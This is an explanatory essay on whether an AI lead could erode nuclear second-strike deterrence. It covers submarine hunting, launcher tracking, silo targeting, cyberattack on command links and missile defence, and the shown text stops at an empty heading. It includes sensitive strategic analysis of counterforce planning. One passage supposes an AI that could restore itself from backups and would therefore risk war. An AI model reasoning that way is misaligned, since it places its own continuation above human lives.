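# Nuclear Deterrence as a Source of Time to Build Stronger AI: Second-Strike Security and Strategic Stability

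## Second strikes, strategic stability and the argument that deterrence buys time

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of dissuading an adversary from attacking, or from some other unwelcome act, by threatening a nuclear response. For most of the nuclear age the threat has rested on retaliation. A state that could still hit back after a nuclear attack gives its enemies a strong reason not to launch one. This protection may not survive advanced AI. A state far enough ahead in AI might become able to find its rival's hidden weapons, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot down any missiles the rival managed to launch. In that case the rival's arsenal would protect it only for a limited time, and much would depend on how long that was and what the rival did with it.

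### First and second strikes

A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear exchange, and a second strike is retaliation by the state that was attacked. The most dangerous first strike is a disarming one, which strategists also call a "splendid" first strike, in which the attacker tries to destroy or paralyse so much of the rival's nuclear force that the attacker could tolerate any retaliation. This requires counterforce targeting, which means aiming at missiles, submarines and command posts instead of cities. A second strike is secure if enough weapons would survive such an attack, and reach their targets, to deter anyone from trying it. When two rivals both have secure second strikes, striking first is suicidal for either of them. This situation is usually called mutual assured destruction, and Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, credits it with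 limiting great-power conflict since the late 1950s.

*AI and ISR*, an essay on AI and military surveillance, argues that deterrence depends on one property, survivability, because warheads that an enemy can destroy in a first strike deter nobody. The number of warheads matters only insofar as it helps some of the force survive. A state that keeps all of its thousand warheads at three airfields its enemy has photographed has a weaker deterrent than a state with one submarine on patrol that nobody can find.

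States have several ways to make a nuclear force hard to destroy. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described them in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that covers AI risk. The United States has a "triad" of land-based missiles, missile-carrying submarines and bombers, while Britain has only submarines. An enemy knows where the missile silos are but must use up warheads to destroy them. Submarines are hard to find because they are quiet and the ocean is large, and bombers can leave their bases when a warning comes. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. The United States does not, because its politicians never thought voters would accept nuclear weapons on the highway.

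Having more than one leg protects a country because a breakthrough against one does little against the others. Better sonar, for example, doesn't help an attacker destroy silos. The attacker has to beat every leg at nearly the same moment, because any weapons it leaves until later may be fired in the meantime. If it had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying all of them would be about 37 per cent (0.99 to the power of 100). In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since one good type of decoy could spoil many shots at once. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation against the real targets. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Would the president believe it firmly enough to launch hundreds of warheads?

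How close to perfect a first strike must be has long been disputed. The dominant view among academics is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. The rival view, known as damage limitation, has long been American policy. Its defenders think that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that an ability to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. Winter-Levy treats the line between acceptable and unacceptable damage as political, not technical. That seems right. Engineers cannot measure a fixed threshold at which a second strike becomes secure, because its strength depends partly on what the attacker's leaders could bear to lose.

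A secure second strike gives a state only limited protection. The American economy is roughly fifteen times the size of Russia's, and the United States has much stronger conventional forces, yet it can't push Russia very far on some issues because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. Nuclear weapons shift the advantage in such contests towards whoever cares more and will run more risk. They limit coercion roughly to measures that don't threaten a state's territory or the survival of its government, which still leaves plenty of room for pressure.

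### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability means that no state gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build new forces. A pair of rivals can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

Crisis stability depends on how strongly each side is tempted to strike first. Suppose two states keep all their weapons on bombers parked in the open, so that whoever attacks first destroys the other's force on the ground. Both might prefer peace, but in a crisis each has to wonder whether the other is about to attack, and whether the other has the same worry. If the weapons are on submarines instead, most of the temptation goes away, because striking first no longer prevents retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed this problem in a joint statement of June 1990, which *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes as the only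 formal agreement on strategic stability to date. The two governments proposed to remove the incentives for a nuclear first strike by giving priority to weapons that an enemy couldn't reliably destroy.

Arms-race stability fails when each side's weapons purchases make the other feel that it must buy more. Measures that strengthen crisis stability can have this effect. A state that worries about its second strike may add warheads, which its rival sees as a better first-strike force. Winter-Levy argued similarly in the 80,000 Hours interview that the moves and countermoves that give some confidence in the survival of second strikes are themselves an arms race, with its costs, hostility and accidents. A government that fears for its communications might let lower-ranking officers decide to launch, which makes retaliation more certain but also raises the chance of a launch that its leaders didn't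 want.

In the situation that AI may create, arms-race stability has probably already gone, because both sides are building or soon will be. It is still unclear whether crisis stability can outlast the buildup.

### Why the pace of change matters

The claim that nuclear weapons mainly buy time comes from *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay published on Substack and then on the discussion site LessWrong, some time after the Trump administration proposed its Golden Dome missile defence. The essay begins with the Cold War, when deterrence survived the invention of thermonuclear bombs of almost unlimited yield, intercontinental missiles, and missiles that carried ten or more warheads each. It attributes this to theory, luck and, above all, the slow pace of change. Each invention changed the balance only a little, and arrived gradually enough for the other side to respond.

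The essayist illustrates this by imagining that the United States had acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their nuclear forces. Soviet leaders would have seen this and been tempted to strike first.

Weaknesses still appeared when change was slow. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times rather good at tracking Soviet submarines. The boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, most famously the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Soviet planners were slow to adapt, but the weakness was in only one leg of their nuclear force and never came near to giving the United States a disarming first strike. Because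 the threat also developed slowly, the Soviets had years to make quieter boats and use them differently.

AI that automates military research might end this. The essay predicts that the US government will turn its most capable AI to weapons development and leap years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. The longer figures are speculative, but even a smaller lead would be enough to cause problems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. At that rate, a countermeasure that took five years to field would have to work against weapons that reflect fifty years' worth of progress.

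Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage, in calendar time, with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster, there will be periods when that state is exposed. This can happen because AI advances very quickly or simply because a bureaucracy is very slow.

The gap between the speeds may be smaller than the headline forecasts suggest. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues, including the political scientist James Fearon, point out that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. A new design for a submarine-hunting drone doesn't threaten submarines until someone builds the drones. The threatened state also doesn't need to match every invention, and many countermeasures are crude and quick, such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and launchers that drive faster.

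The threatened state does need to notice these developments, though. It would almost certainly notice millions of new sensors in the sea or a fleet of interceptors in orbit, but it might not learn until too late about software that finds mobile launchers in pictures the leading state has been collecting for years. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises a related doubt about whether great powers would recognise the threshold of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before someone crossed it. Delaney is more optimistic in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expecting that a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to see what was happening and respond, unless a large algorithmic breakthrough produced a sudden jump.

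### The argument step by step

The threatened state fears that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a phrase the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position; EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry uses the phrase "complete world domination". Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for AI to provide such an advantage militarily. The leap in capability must be rapid or discontinuous, or others will keep up or interfere, and it must undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Delaney distinguishes being nearly certain to win from being able to win with negligible losses, which Delaney calls an overwhelming strategic advantage. A state might be able to defeat China but be unwilling to lose several of its own cities in doing so.

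The essay's argument for how a threatened state could avoid this fate runs roughly as follows.

1. A large lead in AI opens up ways in which the leading state might defeat its rival's retaliation.
2. None of them offers enough certainty in advance, and failure would be catastrophic. So the leading state holds back.
3. While it holds back, the threatened state invests in AI and in its retaliatory force.
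4. These investments restore the doubt about a first strike, and the leading state holds back again.
5. The cycle continues until the flood of new technology slows down. A threatened state that has kept up comes through it; a state with no AI to invest in has gained a delay and nothing else.

The argument relies heavily on step 2, and a toy calculation helps show what that step depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a first strike succeeds completely, *G* what the leading state would gain from success, and *L* what it would lose to retaliation if the strike failed. Attacking beats waiting only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* must be greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If leaders think the loss would be fifty times as large as the gain, they need to be more than 98 per cent sure of success. A threatened state can therefore protect itself without making a successful first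 strike impossible. A few decoys and an extra submarine on patrol may be enough to bring *p* below that threshold.

But *L* depends on what the attacker values. Replying to a reader, the essayist concedes that an agent would need a much smaller lead to be willing to strike if it cared mostly about the long-run future, could rebuild easily, or didn't mind risk. The reader's example was an AI that could restore itself from backups after a war. The essayist says the same of authoritarian governments, which have fewer qualms about sacrifice, so an arsenal that deters one government may not deter others.

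The calculation also assumes that waiting costs nothing, and a state which expects ruin if it waits will gamble at much worse odds.

The essay is most open to challenge at step 4. The cycle works only if each repair is ready before the last one stops working. The essay argues that a state without a comparable AI base can't keep up with its rival's new methods. Lalwani and Winter-Levy are less worried because they think many of the useful repairs need no advanced technology. Their position is strong if AI progress is gradual, and both accept that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation. The disagreement is about how long cheap countermeasures would keep working against a steadily improving opponent, which nobody has tested.

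The essay makes quick judgements about three cases, without attaching probabilities. China would probably keep its deterrent, because its AI industry would let it improve its forces quickly enough to leave the United States unacceptably uncertain about a first strike. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. Unless a country such as China supplied it with computing power and models, its economy and forces would become obsolete and the state might eventually collapse. The small nuclear powers would be the easiest to disempower, because they have fewer warheads, less varied forces and more dependence on outsiders.

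### Spending the time, and losing it

A threatened state can use the time in four main ways. It can strengthen its retaliatory force and build stronger AI, the two options the essay stresses. It can also steal its rival's AI, which the essay leaves out. Delaney points out that a large lead may never open up if a laggard can keep stealing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) deep into a period of rapid progress, although a shortage of computing power could stop the thief from making full use of them. Finally, the state can develop new offensive weapons. The essay mentions nuclear torpedoes aimed at coasts, smuggled bombs and engineered pathogens, which a missile shield wouldn't stop.

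The process can fail because time runs out. If the leading state's methods improve faster than the threatened state's repairs, the doubt shrinks until the leading state can disarm its rival or make demands that the rival no longer dares to refuse.

Deterrence can also fail much earlier, if a state attacks because it expects the time to run out. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed adversary would rationally see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might risk a limited attack on data centres and chip factories to stop it. The leading state could also decide to attack if it believed it could disarm its rival with a first strike this year but not the next. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

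Reducing one of these two dangers can increase the other. A threatened state that is confident its second-strike capability will last has less reason to attack, but it may also be slow to repair weaknesses. If it is frightened, it will work harder on the repairs but also consider attacking more seriously.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

All of this would have little practical importance if the relevant AI were half a century away. The key milestone is AI that can do AI research, because each generation of systems could then help build the next, and a small lead could grow quickly. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since then. By 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, many people expected AI that matches the most competent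 humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade, and a few thought it had already arrived. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that AI has arguably begun to speed up its own development, since AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering.

Not everyone agrees that the feedback will amount to an explosion. Rendall and colleagues list David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) among what may be the strongest arguments that it won't. The experts in the 2023 survey were also divided. Just over half or more of them thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would be more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

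None of these forecasts gives a date for the end of nuclear deterrence. A state with automated researchers would still have to design the weapons, build them, test what it could and persuade its leaders to trust the result. Winter-Levy expects the political and institutional delays to outlast many of the technical ones, though no one knows for how long. The dates still matter to the threatened state. It may have time to design a quieter submarine and put several to sea if automated research arrives in the 2040s, but it will have to start with the submarines it already has if that research arrives in the next few years.

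## What a state with an AI lead would need to defeat nuclear retaliation

The time that deterrence provides ends when the leading state can, within the same hour, find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos before their missiles leave, keep launch orders from getting through, and shoot down whatever the rival still fires. Doing most of these very well isn't enough, because one overlooked submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. How long deterrence lasts therefore depends on which capability takes the leading state longest to develop, and on whether the rival can counter one capability while the leading state is still developing another.

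Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer treatment of the argument in the 2026 article, that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years, most of it spent building things. New satellites would take at least a year or two even if AI did most of the design, a network for watching the oceans two to four years, and a missile shield three to five. The threatened state can hang metal mesh over roads within months, but a new submarine would take at least five to seven years even with very good AI. Since the attacker's systems would be ready before the more thorough defenses, the threatened state's ability to retaliate would depend heavily on how well its quick measures work.

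### How many warheads would land

The attacker's tasks combine by multiplication:

warheads expected to land = number held × share surviving × share receiving orders × share not intercepted

China had about 600 warheads in 2025, according to a Pentagon estimate that Pimpale cites. Suppose an attack leaves 5 per cent of them intact, orders reach 90 per cent of those, and 20 per cent of the warheads launched get past the interceptors. Then an average of 600 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 5.4 warheads land. A much better attack might leave only 1 per cent intact, and better interceptors might let only 5 per cent through. If orders still reach 90 per cent of the surviving warheads, an average of 600 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.27 land.

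Even if only about a quarter of a warhead lands on average, there is about a 24 per cent chance that at least one does, assuming each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

In reality, warheads wouldn't survive or fail independently, because they travel together. Suppose the 1 per cent that survives is an average of two outcomes: a 10 per cent chance that one submarine with 60 warheads escapes, and a 90 per cent chance that nothing does. If all 60 warheads also depend on the same launch order, and the shield stops either all of them or, because of a single software flaw, none, the average number that land is still 0.27. But there is now a 0.45 per cent chance that all 60 land (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05), and otherwise none do. The attacker is much more likely to escape unharmed, but if it doesn't, it loses far more than one city.

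Correlated mistakes are worse for the attacker. If it has missed one of the ways the rival hides its weapons, 20 per cent of the rival's force might survive, and the same gap in intelligence might leave the shield stopping only half of the warheads launched. In that case 54 warheads would land. Even a one-in-ten chance of this raises the expected number from 0.27 to about 5.6, and nearly all of that comes from the case the attacker's planners left out.

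### Finding submarines

In peacetime, submarines at sea are the only part of a typical arsenal whose position an attacker doesn't know. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

AI might help find submarines by extracting a faint signal from many poor ones. In the most plausible version, which Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours, software would combine sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull, satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface, and intercepted communications. Software can't remove the limits of the individual sensors, though. The magnetic disturbance fades with the cube of distance, and a very sensitive detector that China developed in 2017 works at only about six kilometres. Lidar, which measures distance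 with pulses of light, can find a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface but doesn't work through cloud or ice. Wakes grow fainter as a submarine goes deeper and slower.

Pimpale accepts that no single technology would be decisive alone. The attacker would need constellations of radar and lidar satellites to search the oceans for submarines, and fleets of underwater drones to follow the ones it found. The drones currently lack both the autonomy and the quiet, long-lasting power supply they would need, and AI would help more with autonomy than with power. A small detector for the neutrinos that a submarine's reactor gives off could also help, but nobody knows whether it is physically possible.

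Knowing where a submarine was half an hour ago is not enough to destroy it with a single warhead. By Pimpale's figures, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a modern submarine within 2.25 miles. At ten knots, a submarine can move almost six miles in half an hour, so it could be anywhere in a circle more than six times as large as the area one charge covers. The attacker would have to use at least seven large warheads on each submarine or follow it continuously with a drone. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats this as an especially severe limit for China, which has few warheads.

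The defender can confuse the search for its submarines in many ways. It can jam sensors, play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, or lead one of its submarines past friendly warships to expose anything following it. Modern War Institute suggests underwater drones that adjust their signatures to mimic missile submarines. James Fearon wrote the fullest case against a disarming strike for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In it he passes on an odder suggestion from Andrew Lim that, if the oceans became transparent, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could keep them in Lake Superior, out of reach of any hunter.

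Geography makes the search for submarines different for each attacker. American submarines spread out across the deep Atlantic and Pacific, so China would have to search whole oceans. Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", defended waters near home, so the United States would know roughly where to look but would have to search among hostile ships.

Experts disagree about whether new technology favours missile submarines or the forces hunting them. Tom Stefanick, whose 2025 study both Pimpale and Winter-Levy cite, expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years and thinks the side hiding them has more to gain. Pimpale replies that Stefanick may be right about rivals who advance together, but that a large AI lead could put the hunting side years ahead. This argument is fair for sensors and software but weaker for loudspeakers and decoys, which a state can build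 without good AI.

### Tracking mobile launchers

Missile trucks are easier to find because they are large and drive on roads. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and even commercial ones can now pick out a moving truck. These satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, so crews can shelter during a pass and move afterwards. A large enough constellation would close the gaps. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028.

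AI would speed up the analysis of surveillance images, which the United States probably already has more of than its analysts can examine. Winter-Levy points out that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives rivals images and physical details they can use to train recognition software. The software would be useful even if it couldn't locate a launcher exactly, because narrowing the area where the launcher might be would reduce the number of warheads needed to bombard it.

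Pimpale, drawing on a study by Thomas MacDonald, traces several rounds of measures and countermeasures. The defender covers its patrol roads with metal mesh fine enough to block radar. Cameras can see through mesh, so it adds opaque cloth. The attacker then launches satellites whose lasers detect engine exhaust drifting out of the resulting tunnel. The defender responds by sealing and ventilating the tunnel, or by running the trucks on electricity from a rail. By then the defender has turned a cheap force that could use any road into an expensive one in fixed tunnels, much like the shelter networks the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s.

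Decoys can interrupt this sequence at any point. A heavy lorry driving through the same tunnel gives off much the same exhaust as a launcher, and Lalwani notes that every decoy adds a target and makes each detection less certain. In a crisis the defender could also attack the satellites, though that would be provocative.

None of this protects launchers in their garrisons, where Russia and China keep them in peacetime. A surprise attack would destroy them there without having to track them. The defender's simplest countermeasure is therefore to send them on patrol more often.

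### Destroying silos before the missiles leave

The attacker knows where the silos are, but it needs almost a direct hit to destroy one, and the missile inside can launch faster than any other part of the arsenal.

AI could improve missile guidance, much of which is signal processing and software. Pimpale, drawing on the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, calculates that if half of an attacker's warheads landed within 50 metres of their aim point, five kilotons would be enough to destroy a hardened silo. If half landed within 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. A 1986 study estimated that fallout from half-megaton ground-level explosions at American silos would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. Pimpale thinks that accurate low-yield weapons might reduce the deaths from such a strike to tens of thousands, and so weaken the taboo on nuclear use. But with such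 a small warhead, a silo could survive an aiming error that would not have saved it from a larger one.

The attacker would also need a lot of warheads. In 2006, Lieber and Press counted 799 aim points for a strike on Russia and allotted 2,890 warheads to them. Better accuracy would reduce the number of warheads needed, and extra silos would increase it.

The defender can also launch on warning, firing while the attacker's missiles are still in the air. Before the warheads land, sensors must detect the attack and pass the data on, leaders must interpret it and decide, the order must reach the crews, and the missiles must get clear. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which leaves time for all this. A missile fired on a flattened path from a submarine close to the coast can hit inland targets in about ten minutes. Lieber and Press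 thought that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to respond.

AI matters less for this task than for the others because the submarines and missiles already exist. It might find flaws in warning software that would delay a decision or make leaders doubt what their screens show, and it could help plan the attack. The attacker would still have to move many submarines into position over several months without a leak. If the rival noticed, it would send more of its own submarines to sea and disperse its launchers, making them much harder to find.

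The defender can protect its warning by replacing a few large satellites with many small ones, or by shortening the steps between detection and launch. Shortening those steps is dangerous because it leaves less time to recognize a false alarm. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, came within about a minute of telephoning the president because of a false report of hundreds of incoming missiles.

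### Cutting command links

Keeping a launch order from a missile's crew is, for a few hours, almost as effective as destroying the missile. How easy this is depends on where the crew is. Submarines rely on very-low-frequency radio, one of the few kinds that reach them underwater. The land stations that transmit it are large, easy targets. The United States also has aircraft that can transmit it, but it stopped keeping them constantly in the air in 1991, and an attacker could jam them because they have only about a ninth of the land stations' power. Mobile launchers depend on satellites and on high-frequency radio, which nuclear explosions disrupt. Silos can use buried cables, and adding more is inexpensive. Pimpale concludes that an attacker could probably delay orders to submarines and mobile launchers but would struggle to cut off silos.

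AI would most plausibly contribute through cyberattack. Much of the software in these systems is old and probably has flaws, and an air gap, or physical separation from the internet, doesn't fully protect it, since the Stuxnet worm crossed one. The attacker would also need conventional hardware, such as jammers and weapons already positioned near the communications satellites. Winter-Levy argues that keeping access to a rival's nuclear network risks discovery and escalation, and that the attacker can test its malware only on a model of a system that the rival keeps secret.

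Even a successful attack on the links might only postpone retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes launch authority down if the leadership stops responding. The "share receiving orders" in the formula therefore depends on time. A three-hour delay, for example, helps an attacker only if it can find the submarine in that time.

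Fearon recommends stricter air gaps, and strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. Most modern encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but nobody has proved that a quick method doesn't exist. A leading state might find one without its rival knowing, and could then read or forge messages that the rival thought secure. Printed random codes that sender and receiver use only once don't have this weakness, because they don't rely on a mathematical problem. However, couriers have to deliver and guard the codes, and the codes don't prevent jamming.

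### Intercepting the survivors

Missile defence makes up for failures in every earlier task. A system that could stop 20 warheads would be nearly useless against 600 but might be decisive against six.

Existing defences can't reliably stop even the warheads from one surviving submarine. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to about 96 per cent, if their misses are independent, but then the 44 can engage only 11 warheads, and one submarine could launch dozens.

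AI might make interceptors much cheaper and better at telling warheads from decoys. Pimpale expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, and thinks that hundreds of them, each carrying many small kill vehicles, could defend against 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. Lasers could help to identify the decoys. A pulse would vaporise a little of a target's surface, which would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. Software that recognises decoys needs good data about them, however, and Winter-Levy expects rivals to hide that data or falsify it by staging misleading missile tests.

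Interceptors in orbit would attack a missile earlier, while its engine is burning and before it releases warheads or decoys. But they circle the Earth, so only a few would be close enough to any one launch. Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile might take 10,000 interceptors, and that stopping ten fired from the same place would take 100,000. The larger number is the relevant one because a submarine can fire about one missile a minute.

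Pimpale estimates that those 100,000 interceptors would cost roughly $20 billion, half for launching them and half for making them. This assumes that launch costs fall from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100, and that each one-tonne interceptor costs around $100,000 to make, compared with $0.88 million to $1.47 million in today's money in the 1980s estimates that Pimpale uses. Without these two savings, the same fleet would cost roughly $250 billion to $300 billion. The manufacturing cost is the more doubtful assumption, and analysts cited by Albon (2025), in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, see the interceptors themselves as the main expense. Winter-Levy mentioned a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a complete system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

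The United States has started on such a system with Golden Dome, the main defence programme of President Trump's second term. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) calls the space-based interceptors the programme's most contentious element. Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, describes them as a vast constellation that doesn't yet exist and that companies are competing to build. Golden Dome's first large-scale tests focused on command systems and software, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

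Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. Its director said in Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) that the programme had committed 90 per cent of its funding by August 2026. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) reported a warning from the same office that the programme would probably end without more money. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a modest official aim of protecting against rogue attacks and against decapitation, an attack on the country's leadership. That gives Russia and China little reassurance, since a shield large enough to stop a small attack might also stop what was left of a larger arsenal after a first strike.

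The defender can respond by firing many missiles from one place, adding decoys, or using hypersonic gliders that manoeuvre on the way down. It can also retaliate without missiles. Fearon asks why a state couldn't smuggle in small nuclear devices when traffickers smuggle in large quantities of drugs, and points out that Ukraine sneaked drones deep into Russia before attacking its airfields. Pimpale is less impressed by Poseidon, Russia's nuclear torpedo, because it can reach only coastal targets and sonar near the main ports could detect it. Those objections don't apply to a smuggled bomb. The formula leaves out a device already hidden in a warehouse, so an attacker that had cut the figure from 5.4 to 0.27 would still have to worry about one.

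### Cheap engineering and untestable plans

Pimpale expects AI to make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s, mainly by making engineering cheap. On this view, the enormous projects required are physically possible but have been too expensive. If AI did most of the design, testing paperwork and software, military hardware might cost a tenth as much, and a state could afford several of these projects at once.

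The accounts that Pimpale uses as evidence support a smaller reduction. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall by a factor of ten, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by 70 to 80 per cent. Some of that cost could be cut. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can sell for more than $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But Pimpale concedes that mass production depends on unwritten practical knowledge, and calls this the largest technical uncertainty.

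The forecast may be too cautious about software. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day tasks in the early 2030s, but by the end of 2026 the best models already often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The satellites could be designed years before the factories to build them are ready.

Fearon doubts that cheap engineering would be enough. A disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right together, and nobody can rehearse it against the real enemy. If there are 1,000 necessary steps and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them work is about 37 per cent, as in the example of the 100 launchers.

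Engineers would build backups into such a system. If each of a thousand steps fails once in a thousand times, adding an equally reliable, independent backup to every step means that both fail only once in a million times. The chance that the whole plan works then rises to 99.9 per cent. Some failures also wouldn't matter, because another satellite would cover the gap or the missile shield would intercept any missile launched as a result.

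This answers Fearon if the failures are random, as when a pump breaks or a rocket misfires, but not if the original and the backup fail for the same reason. Suppose just one failure in ten comes from a shared cause, such as a decoy that fools both sensors. The chance of success drops back to about 90 per cent, and a third sensor of the same kind would hardly help. No backup can restore surprise, since a single leak can alert the whole enemy force.

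The attacker also can't easily find out whether 99.9 per cent is the right figure. It would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a step fails no more than once in a thousand attempts. It could run those trials on its own rockets, and even practise finding its own submarines, but it couldn't run them on the rival's secret decoys. AI could produce better simulations, but Fearon argues that it would be very hard to tell whether they had become more accurate or just more misleading.

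Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and argues, in Fearon's account, that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that no possible computer could do it, even a quantum one. Winter-Levy isn't sure about going that far, and the doubt seems reasonable, because proofs of this kind usually concern the hardest cases of a problem, while an attacker needs only a good enough answer for one arsenal on one day. The simpler part of the argument, that computing power can't recover information the defender has kept from every sensor, is stronger. Geist also expects AI to improve deception, so the defender may be able to make the hard cases more common.

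The parts of Pimpale's plan are also hard to combine. The strike is easiest as a surprise, while the launchers are in garrison and few submarines are at sea. But the plan also needs a missile shield, which would take years to build and which the rival could see being built. A rival that saw 100,000 interceptors go into orbit would be unlikely to keep its launchers in garrison. Pimpale acknowledges that the shield suits an open bid for superiority better than a secret one, and relies on the attacker overcoming each new countermeasure faster than the defender can produce it.

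Lalwani and Winter-Levy's view is closer to Fearon's. Their strongest argument, like his, is that an attacker could not know in advance that its plan would work. Pimpale makes a better case that such a plan might one day work. These claims could both be true, in which case a state might gain the ability to disarm its rival without being able to tell that it had this ability.

### An attacker that could rebuild

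These calculations assume that the attacker would regard losing five cities as a disaster. The reader who suggested restoring AI from backups imagined an attacker that could accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side, so long as the enemy lost everything, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild. The prospect of being hit by 5.4 warheads would not deter such an attacker.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the certainty an attacker would need depends on what it values. A democratic United States that cared about its citizens would attack China only if it were practically certain of avoiding a catastrophic response. But the essay also warns that automation may make leaders more willing to put civilians at risk, because the government would no longer need them for production or defence. According to the essay, this is more likely to lead to reckless bargaining,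 with more chances of an accident, than to deliberate nuclear war.

Backups also protect less than the objection suggests. Copies of a trained model are easy to scatter, since even a large one takes up only a few terabytes, but chip factories and power stations are much harder to duplicate. Pimpale notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs the main plants that make AI chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, and depends on one Dutch supplier for its most advanced machines. An attacker that relied on a few such plants could save every copy of its AI and still have very little left to run it on. The threatened state might then deter the attacker better by aiming its last few warheads at those plants than at cities.

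## Using the time to strengthen retaliatory and other forces

A state that fears for its arsenal can repair it while its rival is still building the satellites, drones and interceptors that would defeat it. Three durations decide whether the repair arrives soon enough:

exposure = delay in noticing the threat + time to field a countermeasure − time the rival needs to field the threat

Suppose the leading state starts building a fleet of submarine-hunting drones that will take four years to finish. The threatened state notices after six months and needs three years to fill its home waters with decoys and jammers, so these are ready six months before the drones. If AI lets the leading state build the drones in one year, the submarines are exposed for 2.5 years (0.5 + 3 − 1). If the threatened state's own AI then cuts the work on the decoys and jammers to one year, the exposure falls to six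 months.

That remaining half-year is the delay in noticing the threat, which faster engineering can't shorten. The state would need better intelligence, or a countermeasure it began before it saw any threat. Outside analysts, at least, now have less information. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that the treaty's official figures on deployed weapons disappeared from public debate with it.

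The rule covers one threat at a time, so it can make a situation look worse than it is. For example, if a state's submarines are exposed from 2030 to 2032 and its mobile launchers from 2033 to 2034, it can always retaliate with one or the other. The danger arises when these periods overlap. A countermeasure may also help before it is complete, since a third of the planned decoys might create enough doubt to deter an attack.

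### How long the purchases take

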